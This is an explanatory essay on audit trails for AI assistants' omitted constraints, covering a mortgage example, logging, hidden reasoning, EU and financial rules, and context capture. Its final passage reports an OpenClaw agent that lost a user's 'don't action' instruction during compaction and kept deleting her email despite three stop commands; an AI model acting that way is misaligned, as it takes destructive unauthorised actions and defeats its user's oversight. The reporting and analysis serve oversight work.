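# Audit trails for why AI assistants include or leave out constraints in a response

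## What a constraint is, and what an assistant records when it answers

An audit trail is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record from which someone else can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. Banks keep audit trails for payments, and hospitals keep them for changes to patients' files. AI assistants, which use large language models to answer questions in ordinary prose, raise a newer and narrower problem. Several kinds of conditions shape each answer: the user's wishes, the standing instructions of the company running the service, habits the model acquired in training, and caveats in the documents the assistant consults. Only some of these appear in the answer. When one that mattered is missing, a reviewer can often recover what the assistant wrote, but it is much harder to find out why the condition was left out, because no part of the system recorded a reason.

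Each of these conditions is a constraint. A constraint may be an instruction from the user or from the operator, the organisation that builds a model into a service. It may be a rule that the provider, the company supplying the model, trained into it, such as a tendency to decline requests for malicious code. Or it may be a qualification, such as an exception, a fee or a deadline, without which a true statement would mislead. Qualifications come from sources such as policy documents and drug leaflets, and the user's question can oblige the assistant to include one even if nobody has told it to.

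A requirement is a constraint that something must appear in the answer, and a prohibition is a constraint that something must not. A search can find the words that breach a prohibition, but only a reader who already knows what the answer should contain will notice a breached requirement, because the text still reads well without the missing content. An omission is a response's failure to follow or state a constraint that applied to it.

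### A mortgage question

In an invented example, a bank offers its customers a mortgage assistant. A customer who owes £120,000 asks whether she can overpay £15,000 this year, and wants the answer in at most 60 words. The assistant's software searches the bank's documents and retrieves the overpayment policy, which sets a 3% charge on any amount above 10% of the balance. Ten per cent of £120,000 is £12,000, so she would pay the charge on £3,000, which comes to £90. The bank has also written a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation and the user usually never sees. It forbids the assistant to recommend products and requires a referral to an adviser.

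The assistant replies: "Yes, you can overpay £15,000 this year, and it will reduce the interest you pay over the term. Please speak to one of our mortgage advisers before you go ahead."

The 30-word reply recommends no product, sends the customer to an adviser and leaves out the £90 charge. A sentence on the charge would have taken about 14 words, so it would have fit within the 60-word limit. This does not rule out the limit as the cause of the omission, since a limit of 60 words may well push a model towards 30.

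### From the question to the answer

For each response, a language model receives one body of text, called the context, which the operator's software assembles from the system prompt, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the results of any tools. The model has access to the bank's policies and the customer's earlier messages only if the context includes them. A constraint missing from the context cannot affect the answer unless the model learned it in training.

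Constraints go missing at this stage for mundane reasons. In OpenAI's programming interface, a developer can continue a conversation by sending the identifier of the previous response, but the interface doesn't carry over the instructions that came with that response. OpenAI's reference for the Response object, the structure the interface returns with each answer, presents this as a convenience because it makes instructions easy to swap between turns. An operator who overlooks it loses those instructions from the second turn onward. Retrieval can also lose constraints. OpenAI's file search gives each passage a relevance score between 0 and 1, and if the sentence about the charge sits in a different passage from the sentence permitting overpayments, an operator's software may pass on one without the other. In long conversations, compaction replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, which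 may drop a constraint.

One constraint can also override another by design. In OpenAI's interface, instructions with the system or developer role take precedence over instructions with the user role. If the customer had asked which of the bank's mortgages she should switch to, the ban on recommendations should have overridden her request. But the role labels that set this precedence are part of the input. An output message contains either text, with citations and optional probabilities attached, or a refusal. It has no marker showing where one instruction overrode another.

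Some of the context doesn't come from the operator's prompt. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the reasoning feature of its Claude models, explains that the reasoning and effort settings go into the prompt itself. Changing a setting therefore changes the context, even if the bank's own text stays the same.

The model then produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the context and the tokens so far. A sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats. For a context $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

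$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The chance that the answer mentions the charge is the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over every possible answer that mentions it. In general, no single step settles whether the charge appears, though early tokens can affect the chance considerably. After "Yes, you can overpay £15,000 this year, and", the reply is probably less likely to mention the charge than if the last word had been "but". Because tokens are sampled, the same context can also produce an answer that mentions the charge on one run and an answer that omits it on the next.

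Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, which is intermediate text in which they work on the question. Anthropic describes Claude restating the user's request, trying approaches and abandoning those that fail. The £90 could appear in this text but not in the answer. But in the adaptive setting, the default on Anthropic's newest models, Claude can skip the reasoning for a simple request, and a question about overpaying a mortgage might well count as simple.

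Filters can act before, during and after the writing of a response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers, programs that check for prohibited content and can decline a request before any output or partway through it. If the operator has set up a second model as a fallback, that model answers instead, with its own trained rules. When the response isn't streamed, the interface discards whatever the first model had written, and the second model starts without it. Length limits can also cut an answer short. Reasoning counts towards the same limit as the reply, so a long chain of thought may leave too little room for the last sentence, where caveats often appear. The operator's software may then cut or reformat the text before the customer sees it.

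### What the operator has afterwards

The transcript shows what the user typed and what the assistant replied. An operator that logs its traffic also has each request and response, with identifiers, a timestamp, the model's name, token counts and a status. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a request can refer to a prompt template by identifier and version. If the operator uses this, a reviewer can at least tell which wording of the system prompt applied at the time.

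Other useful evidence exists only if the operator asked for it in advance. OpenAI lists extras that a developer can name in the request, including the text of file-search results and the log-probabilities of output tokens. For the mortgage answer, the search results would show whether the search returned the passage on the charge, and the answer's citations would show whether the answer drew on it. If the search returned the passage but the answer never cited it, that would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't explain the omission. Log-probabilities wouldn't explain it either. They might show that "but" was nearly as likely as "and" at the crucial point, though "but" could have introduced any number of caveats.

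Providers restrict access to the chain of thought, which would seem the natural place to look for a reason. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* described nearly the same arrangement as Anthropic's guide.

| Provider | Reasoning text returned by default | On request | In encrypted form | Count of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | A summary, on models that support it | Reasoning items, if the developer asks for them | Yes |
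| Anthropic | None on current models; a summary on some older ones | A summary, which a different model writes | The full reasoning, in each block's signature | Yes |
| Google | None | A summary, which may be empty | A signature in every thought step | Yes |

The encrypted items let a conversation continue with its earlier reasoning intact, but the operator can't read them. The token count gives the exact amount of reasoning but almost no information about its content. In a sample response from OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so 86% of what the model generated stays hidden. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documents a similar field, meant for tracking cost.

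Only the summaries are readable, and they are poor evidence of why a charge is missing from an answer. Anthropic states that summarisation preserves the key ideas of the reasoning. If the summary for the mortgage answer doesn't mention the £90, either the reasoning never included it, or the summarising model left it out as minor next to a £15,000 payment. The operator can't tell which. Anthropic may also redact parts of the reasoning for safety, which leaves a block with no readable text in the response. Even the full chain of thought may not show what actually produced an answer.

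Many companies get their logging with the software they buy. UiPath, which makes automation software, sells a tool that uses language models to extract data from documents. UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions* lists what an entry in the tool's audit log includes: the model version, file name, prompt, settings such as temperature and seed, and raw response. A reviewer can therefore compare the input with the output. The log omits the inputs and outputs of the steps before and after extraction, as well as details of how some features work, and it shows a job that involved several model requests as a single entry. Entries stay visible for 60 days, but administrators can export them to keep them longer. Administrators can also choose not to save inputs and outputs, or have the software mask personal information before it sends a request to the model.

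If the bank's assistant kept its log the same way, the reviewer would have the prompt and the raw reply, but not the passages that the search step discarded or the reply as it was before a final trimming step. The customer might also learn of the charge only from a statement months later, when the log entry was no longer visible.

Some interfaces do record reasons for some of their actions. When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request, Anthropic returns a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation, although both fields can be empty. If a second model takes over, a block in the response names both models and the category that triggered the switch. For about an hour afterwards, the interface may send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model without including this block, so the operator has to infer the switch from the usage figures. OpenAI's Response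 object has a field for the text of a refusal and a flag for answers that a content filter cut short. In one of its other products, UiPath logs suggested labels for clusters of messages "with the reasoning behind them". These records all concern things the system did, such as refusing, changing models or proposing a label, and don't cover sentences the model could have written but left out.

### Why no reason is on file

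When the model drafts the bank's reply, the word limit, the ban, the referral, the policy text and the effects of training all affect the probability of each token at once. A person might instead work down a checklist and leave out the charge for lack of space. An engineer could store every number in the model's computation and still find no entry that reads "charge: left out because of the word limit". Someone has to construct the reason afterwards from evidence, and may get it wrong.

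Ordinary logging doesn't help, because it records events and an omission isn't an event. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for the field that explains why the model stopped writing, including a length limit, a tool call and a refusal. The mortgage answer would have the most common value, which means only that Claude completed its response naturally, and the field for further details would be empty. Both fields would be the same if the answer had stated the charge. A monitoring system that counts errors would miss the omission too. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that such a system misses even refusals, because they arrive as successful responses.

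The evidence that does exist is split among several companies, so the file can be incomplete even if none of them is hiding anything. The bank has its system prompt, its policy documents and whatever it logged. If it bought the assistant from a software company, that company may have records of the retrieval and trimming steps. The provider has the trained rules, the readable reasoning and the classifiers. There may also be a cloud platform between the bank and the provider, since operators can reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. In Google's stateful mode, the server keeps the conversation history, including the reasoning, and the operator's software sends little more than the new message and the identifier of the previous turn. A bank that logged only its own requests would not have stored the context to which the model responded.

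Providers withhold reasoning deliberately. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company wants to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on the outputs of its own. A user could edit the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. On the newest models, the interface now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before a reasoning block are unchanged, and by default it returns an error if they differ. Anthropic applies the check to every account on its two most recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and on several others only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic also cites privacy, since reasoning can contain private information. Encryption keeps a leaked transcript from exposing that information, aided on some models by a rule that only the originating account or a linked one can use a block.

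These are serious reasons, but they concern competitors, thieves and leaks, and a bank reviewing its own mortgage answer gets the same encrypted block. The policy also rules out the most obvious home-made remedy, which is to add a "reasoning" field to the assistant's structured output and have the model fill it in with each answer. Anthropic names such a field as a common cause of refusals on the models that carry this safeguard. The company still allows requests for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of actions taken. An operator can therefore get the model's account of its answer, but not the text the model wrote while working it out.

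### What could have removed the charge

So the bank has a transcript of the mortgage answer, and may also have a request log, a summary of some reasoning, or both. All of the following are consistent with those records.

1. The search found the policy, but the software passed on only part of it, and the part on the charge never entered the context.
2. The policy reached the model in full, and the model applied the 10% to the wrong figure. If the customer first borrowed £160,000, a tenth of the original loan is £16,000, and on that reading she owes no charge.
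3. The 60-word limit led the model to drop whatever looked least essential.
4. The ban on recommending products spilled over. A remark about cost can resemble advice for or against a product, and the model kept clear of it.
5. The referral took the charge's place, as though costs were now the adviser's business.
6. A trained rule was at work, for example a reluctance to quote personal financial figures.
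7. The model often states the charge when it receives this context, and on this occasion the sampling went the other way.
8. A classifier declined the request, and the answer came from a second model that handles caveats less well.
9. The model did state the charge, and the bank's software cut the sentence before display.

Several of these causes can apply at once. The word limit may have excluded the charge only because the mandatory referral had already used 12 of the words, in which case neither instruction alone would have caused the omission. The bank's engineers can repair a search or trimming step themselves, but whoever wrote the system prompt has to resolve a conflict between two instructions, and the provider has to change a trained rule.

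## Deciding what auditors and supervisors must be able to establish

The bank can't investigate all nine possible causes for every reply the mortgage assistant sends, and most replies need no investigation. It has to decide in advance what auditors and supervisors should be able to find out. An auditor examines the records independently, while a supervisor is a manager or public authority responsible for overseeing the assistant's use. Either would want answers to five questions, roughly in this order.

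1. Was the constraint in force when the assistant replied? A constraint register settles this. It is a versioned list of the constraints that apply to an assistant, each with an identifier, source, owner and test. For the £90 charge, the reviewer needs the overpayment policy as it stood that day, and confirmation that it covered this customer's mortgage.
2. Did the constraint reach the model? The evidence is the exact context the model received, including the retrieved passages. Trained rules don't appear in the context, so for those the reviewer needs the model's name and version.
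3. Did the response honour the constraint? The reviewer needs the reply as the model wrote it, the reply as the customer saw it, and a test of what counts. "Fees may apply" mentions a charge without telling the customer that she would pay one, so the register has to say whether that passes.
4. If the response omitted the constraint, what caused the omission? The evidence is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened under other conditions.
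5. Who accepted the result? The evidence is a named person or role, a date, and a note of what that person had seen. No employee reads a live reply before the customer does, so in practice someone accepted the prompt, the policy documents and the test results behind it. Someone else may later accept the findings of a review.

If the bank kept the right records, a reviewer can tell from them whether the charge was in force, whether it reached the model and whether the reply stated it. The cause of the omission is harder because it depends on events that didn't occur. Let $C$ stand for a reply that states the charge, $x$ for the context the model received, and $x'$ for the same context without the 60-word limit. The effect of the limit is

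$$\Delta = P(C \mid x') - P(C \mid x).$$

The log contains one reply to $x$ and none to $x'$. More detailed logging wouldn't help, since the model never answered $x'$. Someone has to run $x'$ several times, because the replies vary, or inspect the model's internal computation. A bank that rents a model through an interface doesn't normally have the access needed to inspect it.

The records shorten the list of causes. If the passage on the charge never entered the context, the bank has found a fault that could explain the omission by itself. If the model's own text states the charge and the displayed text doesn't, the trimming step removed it. The provider's response will usually show a switch to a second model, but it won't show whether the first model would have done better. The other six of the nine causes, from the misapplied 10% to chance in sampling, could all leave much the same log.

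### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main rule on AI logs is Article 12, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and watch how it operates in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even these requirements, the strictest in Article 12, don't include recording why the system produced a result.

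appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, translates it into a log of each run of the model, along with version records for data and training. According to the guide, engineers can use the log to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. That is true only in a loose sense. A log might show that the mortgage assistant omits charges most often when customers ask for short answers, but those customers may also ask simpler questions, and the log can't separate the two explanations.

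Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The six-month minimum is three times as long as entries stay visible in UiPath's audit log. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires of them. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. A bank that develops an assistant and puts it into service under its own name is the assistant's provider under the Act, even if another company supplies the model.

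Article 86 comes closest to a right to reasons. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those in critical infrastructure. A person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender could meet this requirement by explaining that a credit model scored the applicant's income as too low for the loan and that an employee relied on the score. The article does not require deployers to explain why a model left out a particular sentence.

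*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that come under EU safety law. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a classification of high-risk systems that doesn't apply until December 2027, and it is hard to see how anyone could rely on it before then.

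None of this usually applies to an ordinary assistant. Annex III covers uses such as credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's account of the new deadlines. The mortgage assistant explains a policy to an existing customer and does not assess anyone's credit. The bank in the example is also British, so the Act would matter mainly if the bank offered the assistant in the EU. Even then, the Act would probably require little more than telling users that they were dealing with an AI system. That would change if the bank also used the assistant to screen mortgage applicants. Borderline cases may become clearer once the European Commission finalizes its classification guidelines, which it has published in draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

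Engineers also lack a finished European standard for what an adequate log contains. The Omnibus cites delays in technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached formal draft stage in 2025. It covers how events are recorded, and standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

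### What financial supervisors ask for

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers a wider range of systems than the EU does. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, explicitly including AI, that processes input data to generate results. A mortgage assistant fits that definition, whether the bank built it or bought it. According to the letter accompanying the final text, OSFI received requests for three years to prepare and for more guidance on explainability. It added that guidance throughout the text.

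Under the guideline, institutions give each model a risk rating based on factors including customer impact, complexity and autonomy. The rating determines how much documentation, review and monitoring the model receives. For every model it identifies, an institution records at least six items of information in an inventory, including an owner and the risk rating. If the risk is more than negligible, it adds eleven more, including the version, approved uses, known limitations, dependencies, reviewer and approver. None of the 17 items concerns an individual response. The inventory would show who approved the mortgage assistant and for what purpose, but not whether the assistant received the overpayment policy before a particular response. Institutions decide how long retired models stay in the inventory.

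The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued an American version of this approach in 2011, known as SR 11-7. It called for model inventories, independent validation and comparison of a model's outputs with actual outcomes. It defined models in terms of quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score much better than a paragraph of advice. The guidance predates generative AI assistants, so a US bank using one depends on what the agencies have issued since.

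FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, comes closer to addressing individual responses. In 2024 it reminded firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Its 2026 oversight report suggests, but does not require, that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. However, if an assistant's messages count as business communications, US securities rules require the firm to keep them for at least three years. Stored prompts and outputs would help a reviewer establish whether a constraint reached the model and whether the response met it, provided the stored prompt includes everything the software added.

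The main new text for securities regulators elsewhere is the toolkit that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding, non-prescriptive and applicable to everything from older forms of machine learning to AI agents. On recordkeeping, XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the toolkit calls for inventories, logs of AI-generated outcomes and explainability of AI logic. Explaining a system's general logic isn't enough to explain a particular reply. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) announced a further IOSCO review of how firms handle governance, disclosure and recordkeeping.

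| Text | What it asks for | Reasons for a single output? | Does it cover an ordinary assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs of events, kept for at least six months | No | Only if its use is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | For the decision, not the wording | Only if it informs a significant decision in an Annex III use |
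| OSFI E-23 | Inventory, review, monitoring and explainability, in proportion to risk | No | Yes, at Canadian federally regulated institutions, with lighter duties if the risk is negligible |
| SR 11-7 | Inventory, validation and analysis of outcomes | No | Doubtful |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Prompts, outputs and model versions, as a suggested practice | No | At US brokerage firms |
| IOSCO toolkit | Inventories, logs of outcomes and explainability of AI logic | Not specifically | At securities firms, if their regulator adopts it |
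| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logs of events | No | If the organisation chooses to follow it |

A bank could comply with any of these texts and still be unable to explain why its assistant left out the charge. Its duty to mention the charge comes from a different body of law. Under its Consumer Duty, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to give retail customers the information they need to make effective decisions, whether a person or a program writes the message.

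### Duty without evidence

Even these modest requirements can be hard to meet, because the organisation that must explain a decision may not hold the evidence. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) makes this argument about EU law, describing an AI-assisted decision as a series of steps often controlled by different companies, as they are in the bank's case. Many business systems log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents, configuration or later processing. Suppliers also update their models, so a test in autumn may not reproduce what customers received in spring.

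Jankov and Piernot give no figures for how often this happens, and their description doesn't fit every product. UiPath's audit log, for example, does better. But the EU's retention rules have the same weakness. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a deployer that controls few logs has little to retain.

The law offers two partial remedies. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the European Union's Omnibus allows fines for breaching this duty. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies to explain their systems and retain data for an investigation, but only for systems the Office supervises directly, such as those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose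 model. Neither remedy would help with the bank's mortgage assistant, which isn't high-risk and runs on another company's model. Even a company ordered to explain a reply can't recover a retrieved passage that nobody stored.

Audit trails can also lack records of who did what. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors isn't enough to meet Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading of Article 12 is debatable, since the text requires logs of "events" and requires identifying the people who verify a result only for biometric systems. But the point about auditing seems right. If an adviser at the bank had approved the mortgage reply,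 a log of the model's output alone wouldn't show whether she had noticed the missing charge.

The opposing view is that this detail is not worth collecting for low-risk uses. A bank can test the assistant regularly, document its controls and correct what goes wrong without reconstructing individual replies. Supervisors give this view considerable support. OSFI lets institutions exempt models of negligible risk from its full requirements, as long as they approve and track the exemptions. It also allows explainability to vary with a model's purpose and effects, and asks institutions to consider alternative controls for "black box" models. Earlier guidance from IOSCO made continuous testing and monitoring of results central to a firm's duties.

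Auditors can learn a lot from outcome testing without knowing why omissions happen. Suppose the bank asks the assistant 300 questions about large overpayments, and every reply states the charge. If the true omission rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no omissions in 300 replies would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. If 4,000 customers a year ask such a question, a rate below 1% means fewer than 40 omissions, and the bank might reasonably spend its money on refunds instead of investigations.

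But the calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. If the testers never asked for an answer in 60 words, they could get 300 replies without an omission from an assistant that leaves out the charge whenever a customer asks for a short answer. The bank also couldn't use a low overall rate to explain to the customer who paid £90 why the assistant had told her she could go ahead. If the tests did find omissions, the bank would still need to find the cause to know what to repair.

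I think the advocates of outcome testing are right about most of what an assistant writes.

A risk rating like OSFI's applies to a whole model, but one assistant can answer questions about both branch opening hours and early repayment charges. The bank should therefore decide what auditors and supervisors must be able to establish for each constraint as well as for each assistant.

### Which constraints deserve a full record

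A decision record is the entry for one response. It lists the constraints in force, how the assistant handled each one, the evidence for why, and who reviewed it. The bank should keep a decision record wherever a constraint meets two conditions. The first is that leaving it out could make someone lose money, put them in danger or deprive them of a legal right, or put the bank in breach of a legal duty. The second is that nobody is likely to notice the omission in time to prevent the harm. For other constraints, the ordinary log and periodic tests are enough, unless a law specifically requires more.

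Both conditions have precedents in supervisory practice. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq lists three factors in IOSCO's toolkit for judging an AI system's risk: its nature and complexity, the level of human oversight, and the possible consequences for clients and markets. Assessing the consequences includes considering how many clients are affected and whether they have effective means of redress. The toolkit distinguishes four oversight arrangements, in which a person uses the system's output at their own discretion, approves each action beforehand, has the chance to stop it, or plays no part. The Financial Stability Board, an international coordinator of financial regulators, also wants institutions to assess the materiality and risks of each AI use at the outset and afterwards, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

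In the mortgage case, the charge meets both conditions. Omitting it costs the customer £90, and no employee sees the reply before she does. She can't notice the omission herself, because she was asking about something she didn't know. The referral offers some protection, since an adviser would probably mention the charge, but she may pay without calling one. If the bank's payment screen displayed the charge before she confirmed, the case for a full record would be much weaker.

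The ban on recommending products could matter more than the charge, because a customer might take out an unsuitable mortgage on the assistant's advice. But a breach would appear in the reply's wording, so the bank can use software to check every reply before display and open a full record when it finds a possible breach. The referral needs only a check that the sentence is there. The word limit needs no record for its own sake, since the customer can see whether the answer is short.

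The record for the charge should still include the limit, because the limit may be why the assistant left the charge out. So when a question involves a charge, the record should list every known constraint on the reply. It should also give the model version, as a stand-in for trained rules that nobody outside the provider can list.

The bank also has to record this evidence before it knows whether anything went wrong. For every question about large overpayments, it can store the context and both versions of the reply, within privacy and storage limits. It can then investigate causes only for the replies that fail the test.

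## Recording which constraints reached the model

To find out whether the £90 charge reached the model, a reviewer needs a list of what should have been in the context and a copy of what was in it. The list comes from the constraint register, most of which the bank can write in advance. The context is different for every response, so the bank's software has to save a copy each time.

### Building the register

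The system prompt is the easiest place to start. Someone at the bank splits it into rules, so that the ban on recommending products and the referral to an adviser each get their own entry and can pass or fail separately. Policy documents take longer because their qualifications are mixed into ordinary prose. Someone who knows mortgages has to read them for charges, exceptions and deadlines, and record those whose omission could do harm that nobody would notice in time.

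Nobody can enter a customer's own instructions in advance, so software has to pick them out during the conversation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set out usable criteria in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, where they extracted constraints from real coding sessions. The user must have stated the constraint explicitly, it must be specific enough for later behaviour to follow or break it, and it must still apply. The extracting model also has to split compound requests and quote the user's exact words with the message number. A reviewer can then check an entry against the transcript without relying on the model that wrote it.

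For the mortgage question, the register might contain these entries.

| ID | Constraint | Applies when | Source | Owner | Test on the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-01 | State the 3% charge | The overpayment exceeds 10% of the balance | Overpayment policy, version 7 | Mortgage policy manager | The rate, the 10% threshold and the word "balance" are all present |
| M-02 | Recommend no product | Always | System prompt, version 12 | Compliance | Exact sentence present |
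| M-03 | Refer the customer to an adviser | Always | System prompt, version 12 | Head of mortgage advice | Exact sentence present |
| U-01 | Use at most 60 words | This answer only | Customer's message | Customer | Customer's words present |

The "applies when" column prevents false alarms, since a question about overpaying £5,000 shouldn't trigger M-01. The test for M-01 has three parts because a passage could mention a charge without giving the model any way to calculate it. Each entry also needs a test for the reply, because a constraint can be in the context but missing from the answer.

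When the policy changes, the bank adds a new version of the entry and keeps the old one. The software stores the register's version number with each response. Otherwise, a reviewer in March might judge a reply from the previous autumn against a charge that didn't exist when the reply was sent.

### Capturing the exact context

The software should save the request just before sending it, after every step that adds, cuts or rewrites text. An earlier copy would show only what the bank meant to send. The saved request should include the full system prompt with its version number, since the number alone won't show what was sent if somebody later edits the stored text. The bank can store long documents once and refer to them by version and hash.

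For retrieved passages, both sent and rejected, the software should save the search query, the version of the document index, and each passage's source and score. If a step shortens a passage or drops old messages, the software should also save the removed text and the rule that removed it.

The record should also include tool results. If the tool that looks up the customer's balance returns an error or last year's figure, the model can't work out a tenth of the current balance. Some assistants also load notes from earlier sessions, and a customer may have forgotten that she once asked for short answers. The software should save every note it loaded, with its date.

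The settings to keep are the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the limit on output length, and the reasoning and effort settings.

An operator that collects these items through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, should send a test request and check which of them the trace contains, because a trace set up to measure speed and cost needs very little of the text.

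The copy will still be incomplete if the provider holds the conversation history on its own servers. The bank can avoid this by sending the whole history each time. Otherwise it has to keep its own running copy, which it should label as a reconstruction. The copy should also include any encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, even though the bank can't read it.

The provider may also add text. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's interface rejected inputs of about 300,000 tokens for GPT-5.4-mini, although the documented limit is 400,000. The paper suggests an undisclosed internal system prompt as one possible explanation. This is a guess, and 100,000 tokens would be a very long prompt, but an operator cannot rule out a shorter one. The saved request is the closest an operator can get to the exact context.

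### A reason for every item left out

Software that chooses which passages to send to the model can record the reason for each choice at the time. *Exclusion Reasons*, a page from one project's specification for such software, describes a selection report that lists why the software included or excluded each item it considered. Reasons for exclusion come with data. If an item didn't fit, for instance, the report must give its length and the space available so that a reviewer can check the arithmetic.

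The specification defines eight reasons for exclusion, but the standard software produces only four: lack of space, an exact duplicate, an invalid length, and displacement by an item the operator has marked for inclusion regardless of score. The specification reserves the other four for future versions or custom code. They include a low relevance score, which is probably the reason a bank would meet most often. A bank that adopted this design would have to write the code to record that reason itself.

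With that addition, the report for the mortgage question could look like this.

| Item considered | Outcome | Reason and data |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment policy, section 2: the 10% allowance and 3% charge | Included | Scored: 0.93 |
| Overpayment policy, section 1: how to overpay | Included | Scored: 0.90 |
| Website copy of section 2 | Left out | Deduplicated: identical to section 2 of the policy |
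| Worked examples of charges | Left out | BudgetExceeded: needs 700 tokens, 630 available |
| Guide to fixed-rate mortgages | Left out | ScoredTooLow: 0.31, with a threshold of 0.50 |

The fourth row could matter later. The model may have left out the constraint because it calculated 10% of the original loan instead of the current balance, and a worked example might have prevented that mistake. A reviewer who had only the passages sent to the model wouldn't know the examples existed.

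These are the actual reasons, because a fixed rule excluded the item. The report gives the rule and the numbers it used, so nobody has to reconstruct the decision afterwards. A score of 0.31 explains why the guide was missing, but not why the search rated it so low. The duplicate rule also removes only exact copies. If last year's policy with a 5% threshold were still in the index, it would pass as a different document, and both versions could reach the model.

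A selection report covers only the items the software considered. It has no row for a document that nobody added to the index or a passage that the search ranked too low to return. If the register shows that M-01 was in force but its source appears nowhere in the report, the fault lies before selection, in the search or the index.

### How compaction loses constraints

Compaction usually follows no fixed rule that the software could report. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests, so its history grows with every message and result. When the history nears the model's input limit, for example at 95% of it, the software typically has a model write a summary to replace it. The next compaction starts from that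 summary, so it can't recover what the first one left out.

The software can store the full history, but rereading it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising an 800,000-token history from scratch with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 for a single query, and that writing a 100,000-token summary would take about 26 minutes. Stored transcripts can therefore mislead reviewers. A transcript still contains the customer's instruction word for word long after the model stopped receiving it, so someone who reads only the transcript will conclude that the model ignored a rule it no longer had.

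The summarising model also shortens the text before anyone knows the customer's next question, so it may leave out a sentence about overpayment charges that is needed when the customer later asks about overpaying.

An incident in February 2026 drew wide attention to the problem. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to her posts of 23 February, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction during it. The agent then began deleting her email. Her screenshot shows her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it carried on, and she had to run to the computer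 hosting it. Her post received close to 10 million views (Fortune, 2026).

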